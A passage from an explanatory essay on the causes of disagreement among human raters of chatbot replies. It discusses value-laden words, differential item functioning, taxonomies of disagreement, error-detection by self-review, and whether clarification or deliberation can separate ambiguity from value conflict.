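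Developers also need to be careful about applying a group's average to one person. If 70% of volunteers pick the rejection, that result doesn't describe the other 30%, and a volunteer who picked it may have done so by accident.

Asking raters how they understood the phrase would help, but the choice-blindness experiment showed how easily people justify a choice they never made. A rater who has already picked the rejection may say she read "discipline" as hitting, because that makes her choice look sensible.

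Experiments can give stronger evidence of cause than correlations because they change something about the rating session. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes an experiment in which some raters reflect on their identity and experience before labelling posts, while a control group discloses its background only afterwards. If the two groups labelled the posts differently, the reflection would be a likely cause, but it could have worked either by reminding raters of something they know or by bringing their values to mind.

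### Words that describe and judge at once

The problem may lie partly in the words developers use in rating questions. "Harmful" and "respectful" seem to both describe a reply and judge it. The philosopher Bernard Williams called such concepts thick, unlike thin ones such as "good", which express approval but convey little about the thing itself. If a colleague calls a reply cruel, you learn that it is likely to hurt someone and that your colleague disapproves of it.

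Philosophers disagree about whether description and judgement can be separated. R. M. Hare thought someone could accept the description and withhold the judgement. If he was right, a developer could first get raters to agree on what a reply is like and then record how they judge it. Disagreement at the first stage would be ambiguity or a slip, and any that remained at the second would be value conflict.

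John McDowell doubted that value-laden words can always be given a value-free reading. He argued that you may need to understand the concerns of the people who use a word like "cruel" to apply it to new cases. Someone who saw no point in those concerns might never find a feature common to all the cases. On this view, raters can't always agree on what "respectful" means before bringing in their values, because the word may have no value-free reading.

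In a related argument from 1956, W. B. Gallie called some concepts, such as art and democracy, essentially contested. People use the word for such a concept to praise an achievement that has several parts, and they can reasonably disagree about which parts matter most. One person may call a country very democratic because its citizens vote often, while another disagrees because they think equality matters more. Each knows that others use the word differently but still defends their own use, unlike the rater with a vague trade-off weight, who would accept any weight within her range.

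Both ideas only partly fit "acceptable" in the pet prompt. The word is thinner than "cruel" because it means that an action meets some standard, without describing the action. It also sets a minimum, whereas Gallie was writing about achievements. But the standard has several parts, such as pain, risk, effectiveness and custom, and raters can disagree about their importance much as Gallie described.

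David Plunkett and Tim Sundell explain how people can disagree even if they use a word with different meanings. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013) begins with Hare's story of a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals. The missionary and the cannibals both use "good" as a general term of praise, but they apply it to very different people and actions. In *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Plunkett and Sundell argue that this apparent disagreement doesn't show that they mean the same thing by "good", because they may be disputing how to use the word, which Plunkett and Sundell call a metalinguistic negotiation. The speakers rarely discuss the word openly and instead use it in competing ways. In a short summary of the idea, Sundell and Plunkett add that the dispute can also be about how to make a vague word precise.

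Suppose one rater takes "acceptable" to mean approved of by most people, which is similar to a dictionary definition that Reimer and colleagues quote. He thinks most owners approve of a firm hand on the collar, so he picks the list. A second rater takes the word to mean morally permissible and picks the rejection. If she hadn't thought of his meaning, pointing it out might change her vote, and the disagreement would be ordinary ambiguity. But she may already know his meaning and think that a chatbot shouldn't call anything acceptable if it frightens an animal. Explaining the dictionary definition wouldn't change her vote then, because she is voting partly on how the chatbot should use the word.

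The analysis has limits here, since raters don't usually talk to one another and so aren't negotiating in any ordinary sense. Marques also argues, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, that metalinguistic negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine disputes about values. In the pet example, two raters might agree completely on how to use "acceptable" and still disagree about smacking a dog. They might also argue about whether "pet" should include a farm cat without differing in their values.

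### Testing whether groups read an item alike

Psychologists who design tests and questionnaires have long worried that two groups may understand the same question differently. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the trait it measures give the same pattern of answers, regardless of their group. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people in two groups with the same level of the trait tend to answer it differently. For example, a maths problem about cricket scores might be harder for American pupils than for Indian pupils who are equally good at maths.

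To see how the test works, take a simplified version of the model that Reimer and colleagues use for protest actions. Let $\theta$ be how accepting a rater is in general and $\beta_i$ how acceptable action $i$ is. The log-odds that the rater calls the action acceptable are then $\theta + \beta_i$. If two groups may also read an action differently, the gap between their log-odds has two parts:

$$\text{gap}_i = (\theta_1 - \theta_2) + d_i$$

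Here $\theta_1 - \theta_2$ is the difference in how accepting the groups are, and $d_i$ is the extra difference for action $i$. DIF means that $d_i$ isn't zero.

Suppose we ask shelter volunteers and other raters whether three ways of disciplining a dog are acceptable, and suppose everyone within each group is equally accepting. The percentages in this invented example are the shares who say yes.

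| Action | Other raters | Shelter volunteers | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a dog back by its collar | 88% | 73% | 1 |
| Pushing a dog off the sofa | 73% | 50% | 1 |
| Physically correcting a dog | 73% | 27% | 2 |

If we use the collar and sofa items as anchor items, meaning we assume both groups read them alike, the volunteers are less accepting by 1 point and the last item has a DIF of 1. We might then suspect that volunteers take "physically correcting" to mean hitting.

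But we could use the last item as the anchor instead. Then the volunteers are 2 points less accepting, and the collar and sofa items each have a DIF of −1. Perhaps volunteers handle dogs every day and imagine a gentler hold or push than other people do. This explanation fits the percentages equally well. There are three gaps and four unknowns, and each new item would add one more gap and one more unknown. Collecting more ratings would only measure the gaps more precisely.

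Analysts often treat the gap found on most items as the norm. Two of the three gaps here are 1, so the third looks like the exception. This is sensible if only a few items cause trouble, but it fails if values affect how people read most of the items, or a word in the question itself. If all the volunteers took "acceptable" to mean morally permissible, and this lowered their log-odds by the same amount on every item, the test would find no DIF, and the volunteers would look less accepting.

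Even with good anchors, an analyst can't tell from DIF alone what caused it. Volunteers may read "physically correcting" as hitting, or they may read it as everyone else does but object to it more than to the other actions. To conclude that they read it differently, the analyst has to assume that a single general level of acceptance captures everything relevant about a person's values.

*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) applies these methods to hate speech raters. It uses several questions about each piece of content and reports differences in "strict" invariance by age and personality. Strict invariance requires, among other things, that the leftover variation in answers be equally large in both groups, so it can fail because one group answers more carelessly, even if both understand the questions identically. The paper acknowledges that the patterns don't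 directly show how people's beliefs about hate speech differ.

*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) takes a simpler approach and gives each rater a single severity score that applies to every comment. The scores had a reliability of 94%, so the model could reliably tell strict raters from lenient ones. But high reliability doesn't show that raters differ only in severity. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* uses data from the same project and finds that the content that predicts high scores differs between white raters and raters of colour, which suggests that the two groups differ in other ways too.

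The analyst also decides what such a score means, since the same calculation could describe a rater's skill, strictness or values. The underlying model came from educational testing, where the score measures a pupil's ability. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) applies the model without assuming that any label is correct, so it treats the score as a rater's "tendency" to label content as hateful.

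### Misreadings that have nothing to do with values

Many misreadings are much simpler than this. A rater who skims the rejection and misses the word "not" will think the reply endorses physical discipline. A developer can find such raters by asking them whether the reply approves of physical discipline, which has one right answer whatever the rater thinks about animals. A rater who missed the word will probably correct her vote once she notices, without changing her mind about anything else.

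Unknown words are also fairly easy to detect. Suppose the list recommends a prong collar, which presses metal points into a dog's neck, and some raters don't know what that is. The developer could show a short definition to a random half of the raters and compare their votes with the other half's. If the votes differ, some raters probably didn't know the term. The definition should be neutral, since a graphic description of a dog in pain might change what raters care about as well as what they know.

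Researchers have also changed how people interpret an event by changing how it is presented. Scientific American describes a 2016 study in which viewers judged a shooter's actions as more intentional when they watched the footage in slow motion. In other experiments, people thought a confession was more voluntary when the camera focused on the suspect's face than when it focused on the interrogators. Both effects could occur even if all the viewers had the same values.

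These checks can identify many misunderstandings, but they work best when the correct reading isn't in dispute. *Activating the Annotator* uses posts that look like ordinary policy concern or cultural commentary to readers who don't know the exclusionary discourse they borrow from. A developer could explain a borrowed phrase to all the raters, and those who hadn't known it might change their labels. Others might accept the explanation and still doubt that this writer meant the phrase that way. With no right answer to check against, the developer couldn't easily tell whether these raters' doubt came from the text or from sympathy with the writer.

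## Studies that sort disagreements by cause

Researchers have also tried to explain disagreement by examining disputed items one at a time. In some studies they decide for themselves what divided the raters, and in others they ask the raters for their reasons.

### Ten causes of diverging preferences

Zhang and colleagues, whose data supplied the pet prompt, studied two collections of ratings. For MultiPref, four raters compared the two replies in each of about 10,000 pairs. They could call a tie or say that one reply was slightly or significantly better. For HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each reply for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point gap between the two replies' scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They also restored pairs that the public version had left out because raters disagreed too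 much.

The study counted a pair as diverging if raters favoured different replies and at least one had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Raters had significant preferences in opposite directions in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues then read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes.

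| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both replies refuse | 20% | 0% |
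| Errors | Made-up facts, broken output and mistakes | 14% | 24% |
| | Sum | 161% | 162% |

One underspecified prompt told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One reply described what such a server does, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. In an example of verbosity, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift and received replies of 356 and 53 words.

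Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than rater error. They report that factors such as complexity, verbosity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of disagreements. If they are right, averaging the votes is usually the wrong way to handle a disagreement.

### What the cause of a split leaves open

Zhang and colleagues use the pet prompt as their example of a disagreement about safety. The label seems reasonable because one reply lists ways to discipline a pet and the other objects to the idea. But since it describes only how the replies differ, it would be equally reasonable in all three versions of the story told earlier, whether the raters slipped, read "physically discipline" differently or had different values. We therefore can't use it to work out why two raters chose one reply and two chose the other.

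The researchers didn't question the raters, so they had to infer the causes of disagreement from the replies. Any two replies differ in some way, so a reader could find a sensible cause even for a split that four people produced by tossing coins. If one reply is seven times as long as the other, for example, a reader will suspect that length divided the raters. Coding some pairs on which raters agreed would have provided a comparison. If the replies in those pairs differed just as much in length, length would be a poor explanation of the disagreement.

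The list also has no category for raters' own mistakes, so a coder who suspected that someone had clicked on the wrong reply would have had nowhere to record it. The class called "errors" covers faults in the replies, such as made-up facts, which some raters may miss or consider less serious than others do. The low share of rater error therefore partly results from how the researchers designed the list.

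Slips could produce a lot of disagreement. Gordon and colleagues estimated that raters of toxic comments depart from their usual answer 12.2% of the time. If four raters shared the same preference on every pair, but each independently recorded the opposite one at that rate, they would split on about 41% of pairs, close to the 39% in MultiPref. A split rate of 39% is therefore not in itself evidence of differing preferences. The calculation doesn't show that slips caused the splits in MultiPref, because the task and the raters were different.

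Zhang and colleagues' reward models provide better evidence for their conclusion. One of the models could predict from the text, somewhat better than chance, which pairs would seriously divide raters. It could not have done so if the disagreements came only from slips that were equally likely on every pair. But slips may be more common on some pairs, such as those where both replies are long and technical.

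*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used a mouse-tracking interface to record which parts of a prompt and its two replies each rater read. In this dataset, raters who read less of a reply did not disagree more with others. That counts against skimming as a major cause of disagreement, though a rater can also read every word inattentively. The paper still calls it difficult to tell whether disagreement comes from differing opinions, low confidence or inconsistent quality.

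### Several causes for one disagreement

The percentages in the table add up to about 160% because Zhang and colleagues could assign several causes to a pair. Part of the excess may come from counting the same refusal twice, since a pair in which a chatbot refuses a dangerous request could count under both "safety" and "one reply complies, the other refuses". Without the two rows that describe which replies refused, the totals are still 136% for MultiPref and 158% for HelpSteer2. If no pair had more than two of the remaining causes, about a third of the MultiPref pairs and about three-fifths of the HelpSteer2 pairs would have had two.

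The necklace example could be such a pair. The user didn't mention a budget or whom the gift was for, so a coder could attribute the disagreement to the prompt as well as to the length of the replies. If the prompt had included those details, raters who preferred the long reply only because it covered more possibilities might have changed their minds, while raters who like detail might still have preferred it. The table would count the pair under both causes without showing which cause affected which rater, or whether either alone would have made them disagree.

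The share of disagreements due to each cause also depends on the prompts. Safety accounted for 16% of the disagreements in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset Anthropic collected to train harmless chatbots. A developer can't assume the shares will be similar in a new dataset.

### Agreement among the coders

To check their list, three of the researchers independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. They measured agreement with two statistics, both of which are 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa, which counts a match only if two coders list exactly the same causes, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, in the version they used, gives partial credit when the lists overlap. For example, "verbosity" and "verbosity, format" get a third of the credit for a full match. Alpha was 0.68 for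 MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

These are moderate results. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a fraction of the most it could exceed it. If two coders would produce the same list by chance on 10% of pairs, a kappa of 0.59 means that they produced the same list on about 63% of pairs and disagreed about at least one cause on the rest.

The coders had also devised the categories together, so people outside the team might agree with them less. Even perfect agreement would not show that the causes they assigned were correct. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, point out that people may agree because they share flawed assumptions. Three coders who all assume that a difference in length explains a split will agree whether or not the raters cared about length.

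### Two causes with the same remedy

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec developed their own list of causes from a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They argue that problems which look alike in the finished labels need different remedies because they have different sources. They identify five:

| Source | What goes wrong | Suggested remedies |
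|---|---|---|
| Error | The rater did not follow the instructions | Retrain raters, give feedback or filter raters |
| Ambiguity | The instructions do not determine the label | Improve the instructions or refine the labels |
| Impossibility | The item does not contain enough information | Reprocess or filter the data |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on values, beliefs, opinions or assumptions | Improve the instructions or refine the labels |
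| Identity | The rater is not the kind of person, or thing, whose answer the team wanted | Filter raters |

"Identity" covers cases such as an AI model rating replies when the team wanted human preferences. The model's rating may be unsuitable even if it matches the one a person would have given.

Ambiguity and subjectivity have the same remedies in this table, although different remedies were the main reason to separate the sources. Better instructions make sense for ambiguity. For subjectivity, they would usually settle the conflict for the raters, as in the third pet story, so they suit a company that wants its policy enforced but not one that wants to learn what people value. (Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers mention another option, which is to keep every label instead of reducing them to one.)

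Harvey and colleagues recommend finding the source of a problem before trying to correct it, and suggest asking raters the same question twice "to distinguish ambiguity from subjectivity". They also mention using repeated questions to distinguish subjectivity from random error. Repeated questions are better suited to this second use, because a rater's interpretation of a prompt can be as stable as her values.

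Their advice to look for the source of a disagreement is still sensible, because a wrong guess can harm people. They cite a study of managers who blamed low agreement on rater error and refused to pay many of the raters, even though widespread disagreement more likely meant that the task was unclear.

### Different lists, different boundaries

Earlier researchers divided the causes differently. According to *Beyond Consensus*, Basile and colleagues (2021) attributed disagreement to differences between individuals, features of the item and inconsistency in the context. Sandri and colleagues (2023) proposed sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity as causes, and found that subjectivity was the main cause of disagreement about offensive language. *Beyond Consensus* objects that Sandri and colleagues classified texts and inferred from them how the raters contributed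 to the disagreement. A coder might attribute a disagreement to personal bias because the text is on a divisive topic, without knowing anything about the raters.

Newer papers still classify the causes differently. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) describes a scheme with the same four causes as Sandri and colleagues' and groups ambiguity, missing information and sloppy work as "noise-driven". *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups careless raters with unclear guidelines and missing context as problems with task design. It puts ambiguity in the text and differences in raters' perspectives in two separate classes.

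The table shows how four of the schemes would probably classify the three versions of the pet story.

| Scheme | Two raters slipped | Raters read "discipline" differently | Raters had different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandri and colleagues | Sloppy annotation | Ambiguity or missing information | Subjectivity |
| Zhang and colleagues | No category; probably safety | Underspecified prompt, safety or both | Safety |
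| *Beyond Majority Voting* | Task design | Ambiguous text, or task design if context was missing | Raters' perspectives |
| Harvey and colleagues | Error | Impossibility | Subjectivity |

Most of the schemes have a category for each story, but a coder has to know which story is true to choose the right category. The four votes and the two replies don't provide that information.

### Raters who judge their own explanations

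Research on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, has moved toward asking raters for their reasons. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) derived a list of reasons for disagreement from the linguistic properties of the sentences. The following year, Jiang and colleagues instead asked raters to explain each label as they gave it. They found that people who chose the same label often had different reasons, which a count of votes would not have shown.

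*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used a second round of annotation to separate errors from legitimate variation. In the first round, four raters labelled the 500 sentence pairs that Chew and colleagues later reanalysed, and explained each label in one sentence. In the second, they saw everyone's explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if none of the raters who chose it approved their own explanation in the second round.

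Some of the errors look like slips. One rater marked a sentence about Jesuits in Asia as following from another, and explained that both "suggest that the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence mentions a speaker, so the explanation may have belonged to a different item. All four raters, including the one who wrote it, later rejected the explanation.

Other cases are harder to interpret. One text says that the price of a newspaper insert "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and raters had to judge the claim that inserts can cost as much as $5. One rater called this a contradiction because the text says 5 or 6 cents. In the second round, the same rater rejected their own explanation, but two of the other three accepted it. By then the rater had seen a colleague's explanation that the text gives only the lowest price. The rater may have noticed a slip or may have found the colleague's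 argument convincing, and the method counts both as errors.

Raters approved 88.6% of their own explanations, and 129 of the 878 labels failed the test. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report self-identified errors on 188 of the 500 items. That figure must include items on which a rater withdrew an explanation but the label still passed, since 129 failed labels can cover at most 129 items. Removing the withdrawn explanations raised Krippendorff's alpha for the raters' labels from 0.35 to 0.50. Most of the variation remained, as the average number of different labels per item fell only from 1.76 to 1.5.

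The same data show how difficult it is to recognise another person's errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how often the other raters had approved the explanations for them. The original raters had withdrawn only 47 of the 100 lowest-ranked labels. GPT-4, the best of the AI systems tested, did about as well, with 46 withdrawn labels in its top 100. A random choice of 100 labels would have included about 15, so the explanations clearly helped. But the raters were trained in linguistics and could read each other's reasons. Zhang and colleagues had only the replies and the votes, so they would presumably have found it harder still to recognise a slip.

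A rater's verdict on her own work is also an imperfect standard. In Chew and colleagues' analysis, raters differed greatly in how often they rejected their own explanations. Someone one standard deviation above the average had about 3.3 times the odds of doing so. Across all the judgements, verdicts depended heavily on who was judging and little on who had written the explanation. The raters with many "errors" may therefore have been strict judges of everyone's work, including their own, rather than careless. This conclusion is tentative because there were only four raters.

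Like other repeat tests, this one misses errors that a person repeats. If a rater misread "as low as" in both rounds, the method would record her label as legitimate variation.

### What reasons add to a vote

Despite these problems, a rater's written reason can reveal differences that don't show in a vote. Two raters might both reject the list of ways to discipline a pet, one writing that nobody should hit a dog and the other that even a light smack is wrong. Clearer wording could change the first rater's vote but probably not the second's. A vaguer reason, such as "this reply is more responsible", could have come from either rater.

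Chew and colleagues believe that the explanations in the VariErr dataset capture the raters' reasoning at the time rather than a justification invented later. Explaining a label immediately reduces forgetting, but the stated reason may still not be what produced the label, because a rater may choose on impulse and then look for something to write. People in Wu's experiment readily justified replies they had rejected moments earlier. A rater who knows she will have to explain her choice might also pick whichever label is easier to defend.

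Researchers can avoid some of this by asking raters for their interpretation instead of their reason. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers of six languages analyse just under 3,000 Reddit comments with the surrounding conversation visible. The raters recorded what each comment implies, whom it is about, and what attitude its author takes to the implied claim. Two people who both call a comment toxic may have understood it differently. Schouten and colleagues conclude that apparent disagreements often reflected defensible alternative interpretations rather than noise.

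The order of the questions limits what this design can show. Raters first say whether a comment might be toxic or otherwise negative towards someone, and whether it argues against the previous comment. If they answer no to both, they move on to the next comment. So when one rater sees an insult and another sees nothing wrong, the dataset contains only the first rater's interpretation. To find out whether the second rater missed the implication or noticed it and didn't mind, the researchers would have to ask both raters what the comment implied.

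### Is moderate agreement about causes enough?

These studies could be defended on the grounds that developers deciding how to spend their money may need only a rough estimate of how common each cause is, not the exact cause of every disagreement. Suppose that unclear prompts cause 20% of disagreements, and that a coder recognises four-fifths of these cases but also blames the prompt in a tenth of the others. The coder would report 24%, which is close enough to justify teaching a chatbot to ask for clarification. By comparison, chance alone could move the estimate by about 8 points in either direction in a sample of 100 disagreements.

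The same coder would be much less reliable about individual items. Out of every 100 disagreements, the coder would blame 24 on the prompt, and eight of those 24 would have another cause. These errors matter much more if the developer deletes labels or stops paying raters than if the developer only adds a line of context to those items, which takes little work and is easy to undo.

Some decisions depend mainly on whether people disagree, and less on why. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model to find the prompts most likely to divide raters in WildBench, a test in which an AI model scores chatbots' replies. Among the 50 most divisive prompts, they found 21 on which some chatbots complied and others refused, and the AI judge preferred the complying reply every time. In six cases, a chatbot asked the user to clarify an unclear prompt, and the judge preferred a different reply in five of them.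 Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from tests of general ability, so that chatbots don't lose points for following a reasonable policy. A developer can do this without knowing whether people disagree because a prompt is unclear or because their values differ. If raters disagreed only through carelessness, the developer would lose a usable test question, which is a minor loss.

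The defence is weakest when a developer has to choose between averaging the votes and preserving the disagreement. Coders' random mistakes may partly cancel out in the totals, but an assumption they all share won't. If they have no category for raters' slips, they will attribute every slip to style, safety or some other difference between the replies. The estimate of genuine disagreement will then be too high, however many items they code and even if their agreement reaches a kappa of 0.9.

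## Clarification and deliberation as tests that change preferences

When raters disagree about an item, a developer could test for the cause by explaining the item or letting the raters discuss it, then asking them to vote again. She would label disagreement that disappears as ambiguity and disagreement that remains as value conflict. This seems better than guessing the cause from the text, because she changes something and observes the result.

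### What the test has to assume

Suppose a rater's vote depends on how she reads the item, how she weighs the considerations, and whether she makes a mistake. Clarification or deliberation identifies ambiguity only if it changes how she reads the item without changing how she weighs the considerations. The developer also needs some way to account for mistakes.

In the pet example, deliberation could change a rater's weights. The list of ways to discipline a pet scores $7w - 4$ higher than the rejection, where $w$ is the weight on helpfulness. Suppose Eve's weight is 0.65, so she picks the list, and Finn's is 0.50, so he picks the rejection. They read the prompt in the same way. While they talk, Finn describes a dog that flinched whenever anyone raised a hand, and Eve's weight falls to 0.55. The list's lead drops from 0.55 to −0.15, and she switches to the rejection. Because they now agree,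 the developer records their disagreement as ambiguity, although it was a value conflict and Finn had persuaded Eve to change her weight.

Eve and Finn might instead both have vague weights between 0.50 and 0.65. They voted differently because each had to choose. In the discussion, they agree that safety should take priority in close cases, and both use 0.50 from then on. They settled on a weight for the first time, rather than correcting a misunderstanding of the prompt or giving up a view, and they might have settled on a different weight with a different partner.

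The test can also fail in the other direction. Two raters can talk for ten minutes without discovering that one of them took "physically discipline" to mean hitting. They would still disagree, and the developer would count the misreading as a value conflict.

### Guidelines that decide the question

Written guidelines are the usual way to clarify a rating task. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive guidelines, under which raters give their own view, from prescriptive guidelines, under which raters apply one view that the developer has written down. To illustrate the difference, they randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

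| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Two raters with detailed guidelines disagreed on about 6% of posts, compared with 26% for two raters who gave their own view. About three-quarters of the disagreement over hate speech therefore counts as ambiguity under the test, but a rater can apply a company's criteria perfectly and still think they are wrong. Röttger and colleagues likewise say that the guidelines led raters to apply a specified belief instead of their own. They asked the guided group only whether each post met the criteria. If they had also asked for personal opinions, those might have differed about as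 much as the other group's did.

The short definition is closer to a pure clarification because it explains the word but leaves most cases open. It didn't raise agreement, and raters who received it disagreed on much the same posts as raters who gave their own view. This suggests that lacking a definition wasn't the only reason raters disagreed, although a better definition might have helped.

It can be hard to tell whether a guideline clarifies an item or settles a value question about it. "The user means a firm hand on the leash" adds a fact about the pet prompt, while "prefer the reply that discourages harm" tells raters which value to favor. Many guidelines do both. If a developer writes that a slur is hateful even when the speaker is joking, she tells raters how to use the word "hateful" and also decides that intent doesn't excuse a slur.

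Chen and Zhang let raters write the guidelines. Their method first asks each rater for a range of acceptable scores instead of a single score. Wide ranges count as ambiguity, and ranges that overlap less than chance would predict count as disagreement. Ambiguous items receive extra context, while disputed items go to a small group, which discusses them and proposes a rule for similar cases. (A rater with a vague trade-off weight would also give a wide range, but extra context about the item wouldn't necessarily narrow her weight.)

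The instructions for these discussions show how a rule can create agreement. In a practice task, people compare the sizes of circular objects, some thicker than others. They may propose that only the circle counts or that the object taking up more space is bigger, and the instructions say that "there is no single correct answer". Either rule would make later raters agree with each other, but the two rules would sometimes give opposite answers. In the real tasks, the new guidelines reduced disagreement on the most disputed tenth of items by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for online comments. Each task had 50 items, so each result covers only about five. Chen and Zhang's guidelines evidently helped raters coordinate, but we can't tell from the reductions how many of the original disputes were misunderstandings.

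*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters usually don't record which guideline they based each label on, and proposes that they report it. A developer could then count how many agreements depend on a rule that settles a question of value.

### Correction, persuasion and conformity

Discussion works best when there is a right answer to find. In *Cicero* (2018), online workers argued about difficult items over several turns, and their individual accuracy on a task based on the word game Codenames rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. Most of the disagreement that discussion removed on that task was error, so a developer can't assume that disagreement came from ambiguity just because a successful discussion resolved it.

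Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, compared an objective and a subjective classification task. Whether workers resolved a disagreement depended on how strongly they disagreed at first and on their reasons for disagreeing, as a developer would hope, but also on how much and how well they discussed the case. So if four tired raters give up on the pet prompt after two messages, the developer will record a value conflict, even though more patient raters with the same initial views might have cleared up a misunderstanding.

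Raters may also agree because they copy one another. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group of actors give a plainly wrong answer. They went along with the group about a third of the time, and much less often when they could write their answers privately. The lines were unambiguous, and agreeing with the group didn't mean anyone had understood them better.

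Agreement can rise quickly once raters see other answers. For *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of group discussions about chess puzzles, 12 trainee raters labelled 34 remarks, looked at the reference labels and revised their own. Average agreement with the reference rose from 65.4% to 92.3%. According to the paper, the second figure should not be treated as independent reliability, because it measures how far the trainees responded to the reference.

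AI models used as raters can converge too. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) describes three models that graded students' spoken exams. In the first group of students, all three gave the same grade 29% of the time when they worked alone and 74% after each had received the others' assessments. The three models' scores averaged about 14.3 out of 20 both before and after, and each model moved between about half and two-thirds of the way towards that average. The most lenient model, which began 2 points above the average, changed its scores most. The paper takes this as a sign of real revision and not just of splitting the difference, but splitting the difference would produce the same pattern, since the model furthest from the average has the furthest to move.

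A researcher can separate the effect of hearing arguments from the effect of joining a group. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges choose the statement they believe, read a debate, and choose again. They then enter a group phase, where they discuss the question freely, discuss it until they reach a consensus, or vote without discussion. The change between the first and second choices shows the effect of the arguments before the judges could influence one another. When the rules require consensus, the judges must give one answer as a group, so their agreement is not evidence of what each judge thinks.

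Raters can also deliberate without a group. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (2025), they deliberate with an AI model that asks Socratic questions, with the aim of preserving individual perspectives. This avoids pressure from a majority, but the model's questions still affect which considerations raters think about, so their preferences may change along with their understanding.

### Deliberative polls and an AI mediator

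Political scientists have studied such changes on a much larger scale. In a deliberative poll, people answer a survey, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts and answer the survey again. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff et al., 2026) analysed two online polls run with Meta, one on safety and governance in the "metaverse" and the other on generative AI. Each had a control group that answered the survey twice without briefing or discussion.

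| | 2022, discussion | 2022, control | 2023, discussion | 2023, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| Median change in the variance of answers | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |
| "No opinion" answers, before and after | 7.3%, 3.3% | 9.4%, 7.6% | 9.2%, 5.9% | 8.3%, 8.2% |

The control groups' answers moved closer together even though nobody had explained anything to them. In 2022 their median reduction was larger than the discussion groups'. Without a control group, a researcher would have credited the 4% reduction to deliberation. Discussion also drove answers apart on 28 questions that year, so even if it removed misunderstandings, it didn't reliably bring people together.

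The fall in "no opinion" answers is also a problem for the test. Some participants apparently formed a view during the event, so if they then agreed with their neighbours, there was no earlier disagreement to explain.

Goyal and colleagues also used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how far people kept the same order from most opposed to most supportive. A value of 1 means the order did not change. The median was 0.248 after discussion and 0.296 in the control group in 2022, and 0.327 and 0.385 in 2023, so discussion changed the order more than a second survey did. In the pet example, the two raters who chose the list and the two who chose the rejection might all switch sides. The developer would see a two-against-two split both times and conclude that the disagreement had survived, although every rater had changed their mind.

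A third event, with 617 participants from American colleges, had no control group, but Goyal and colleagues linked what people said in each of 116 groups to later changes of opinion. They used an AI model to score statements as opposing (0), neutral (1) or supporting (2) a proposal. When average support in a group was one point higher, its members moved 1.6 points further towards the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10. The shift was 1.2 points among people who had said nothing on the topic. The link was stronger in groups that gave better justifications, while new information made no detectable difference.

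The result looks more like persuasion or social influence than learning. If discussion worked mainly by filling gaps in people's knowledge, we would expect new information to matter. The evidence is only suggestive, because the estimate for new information was imprecise and the briefing materials could have changed both what people said and what they later thought.

Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator that collects each participant's written opinion, drafts a statement of common ground, and revises it after participants criticise it. In a study with 5,734 participants, people preferred these statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. Simply sharing opinions with others did not reduce division. But Tessler and colleagues trained the mediator to find common ground, so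 participants may have converged because they understood one another better, or because they moved towards a well-written compromise that they had helped to draft. A developer therefore couldn't use the convergence to work out how much of the original disagreement was misunderstanding.

### Changing your mind alone

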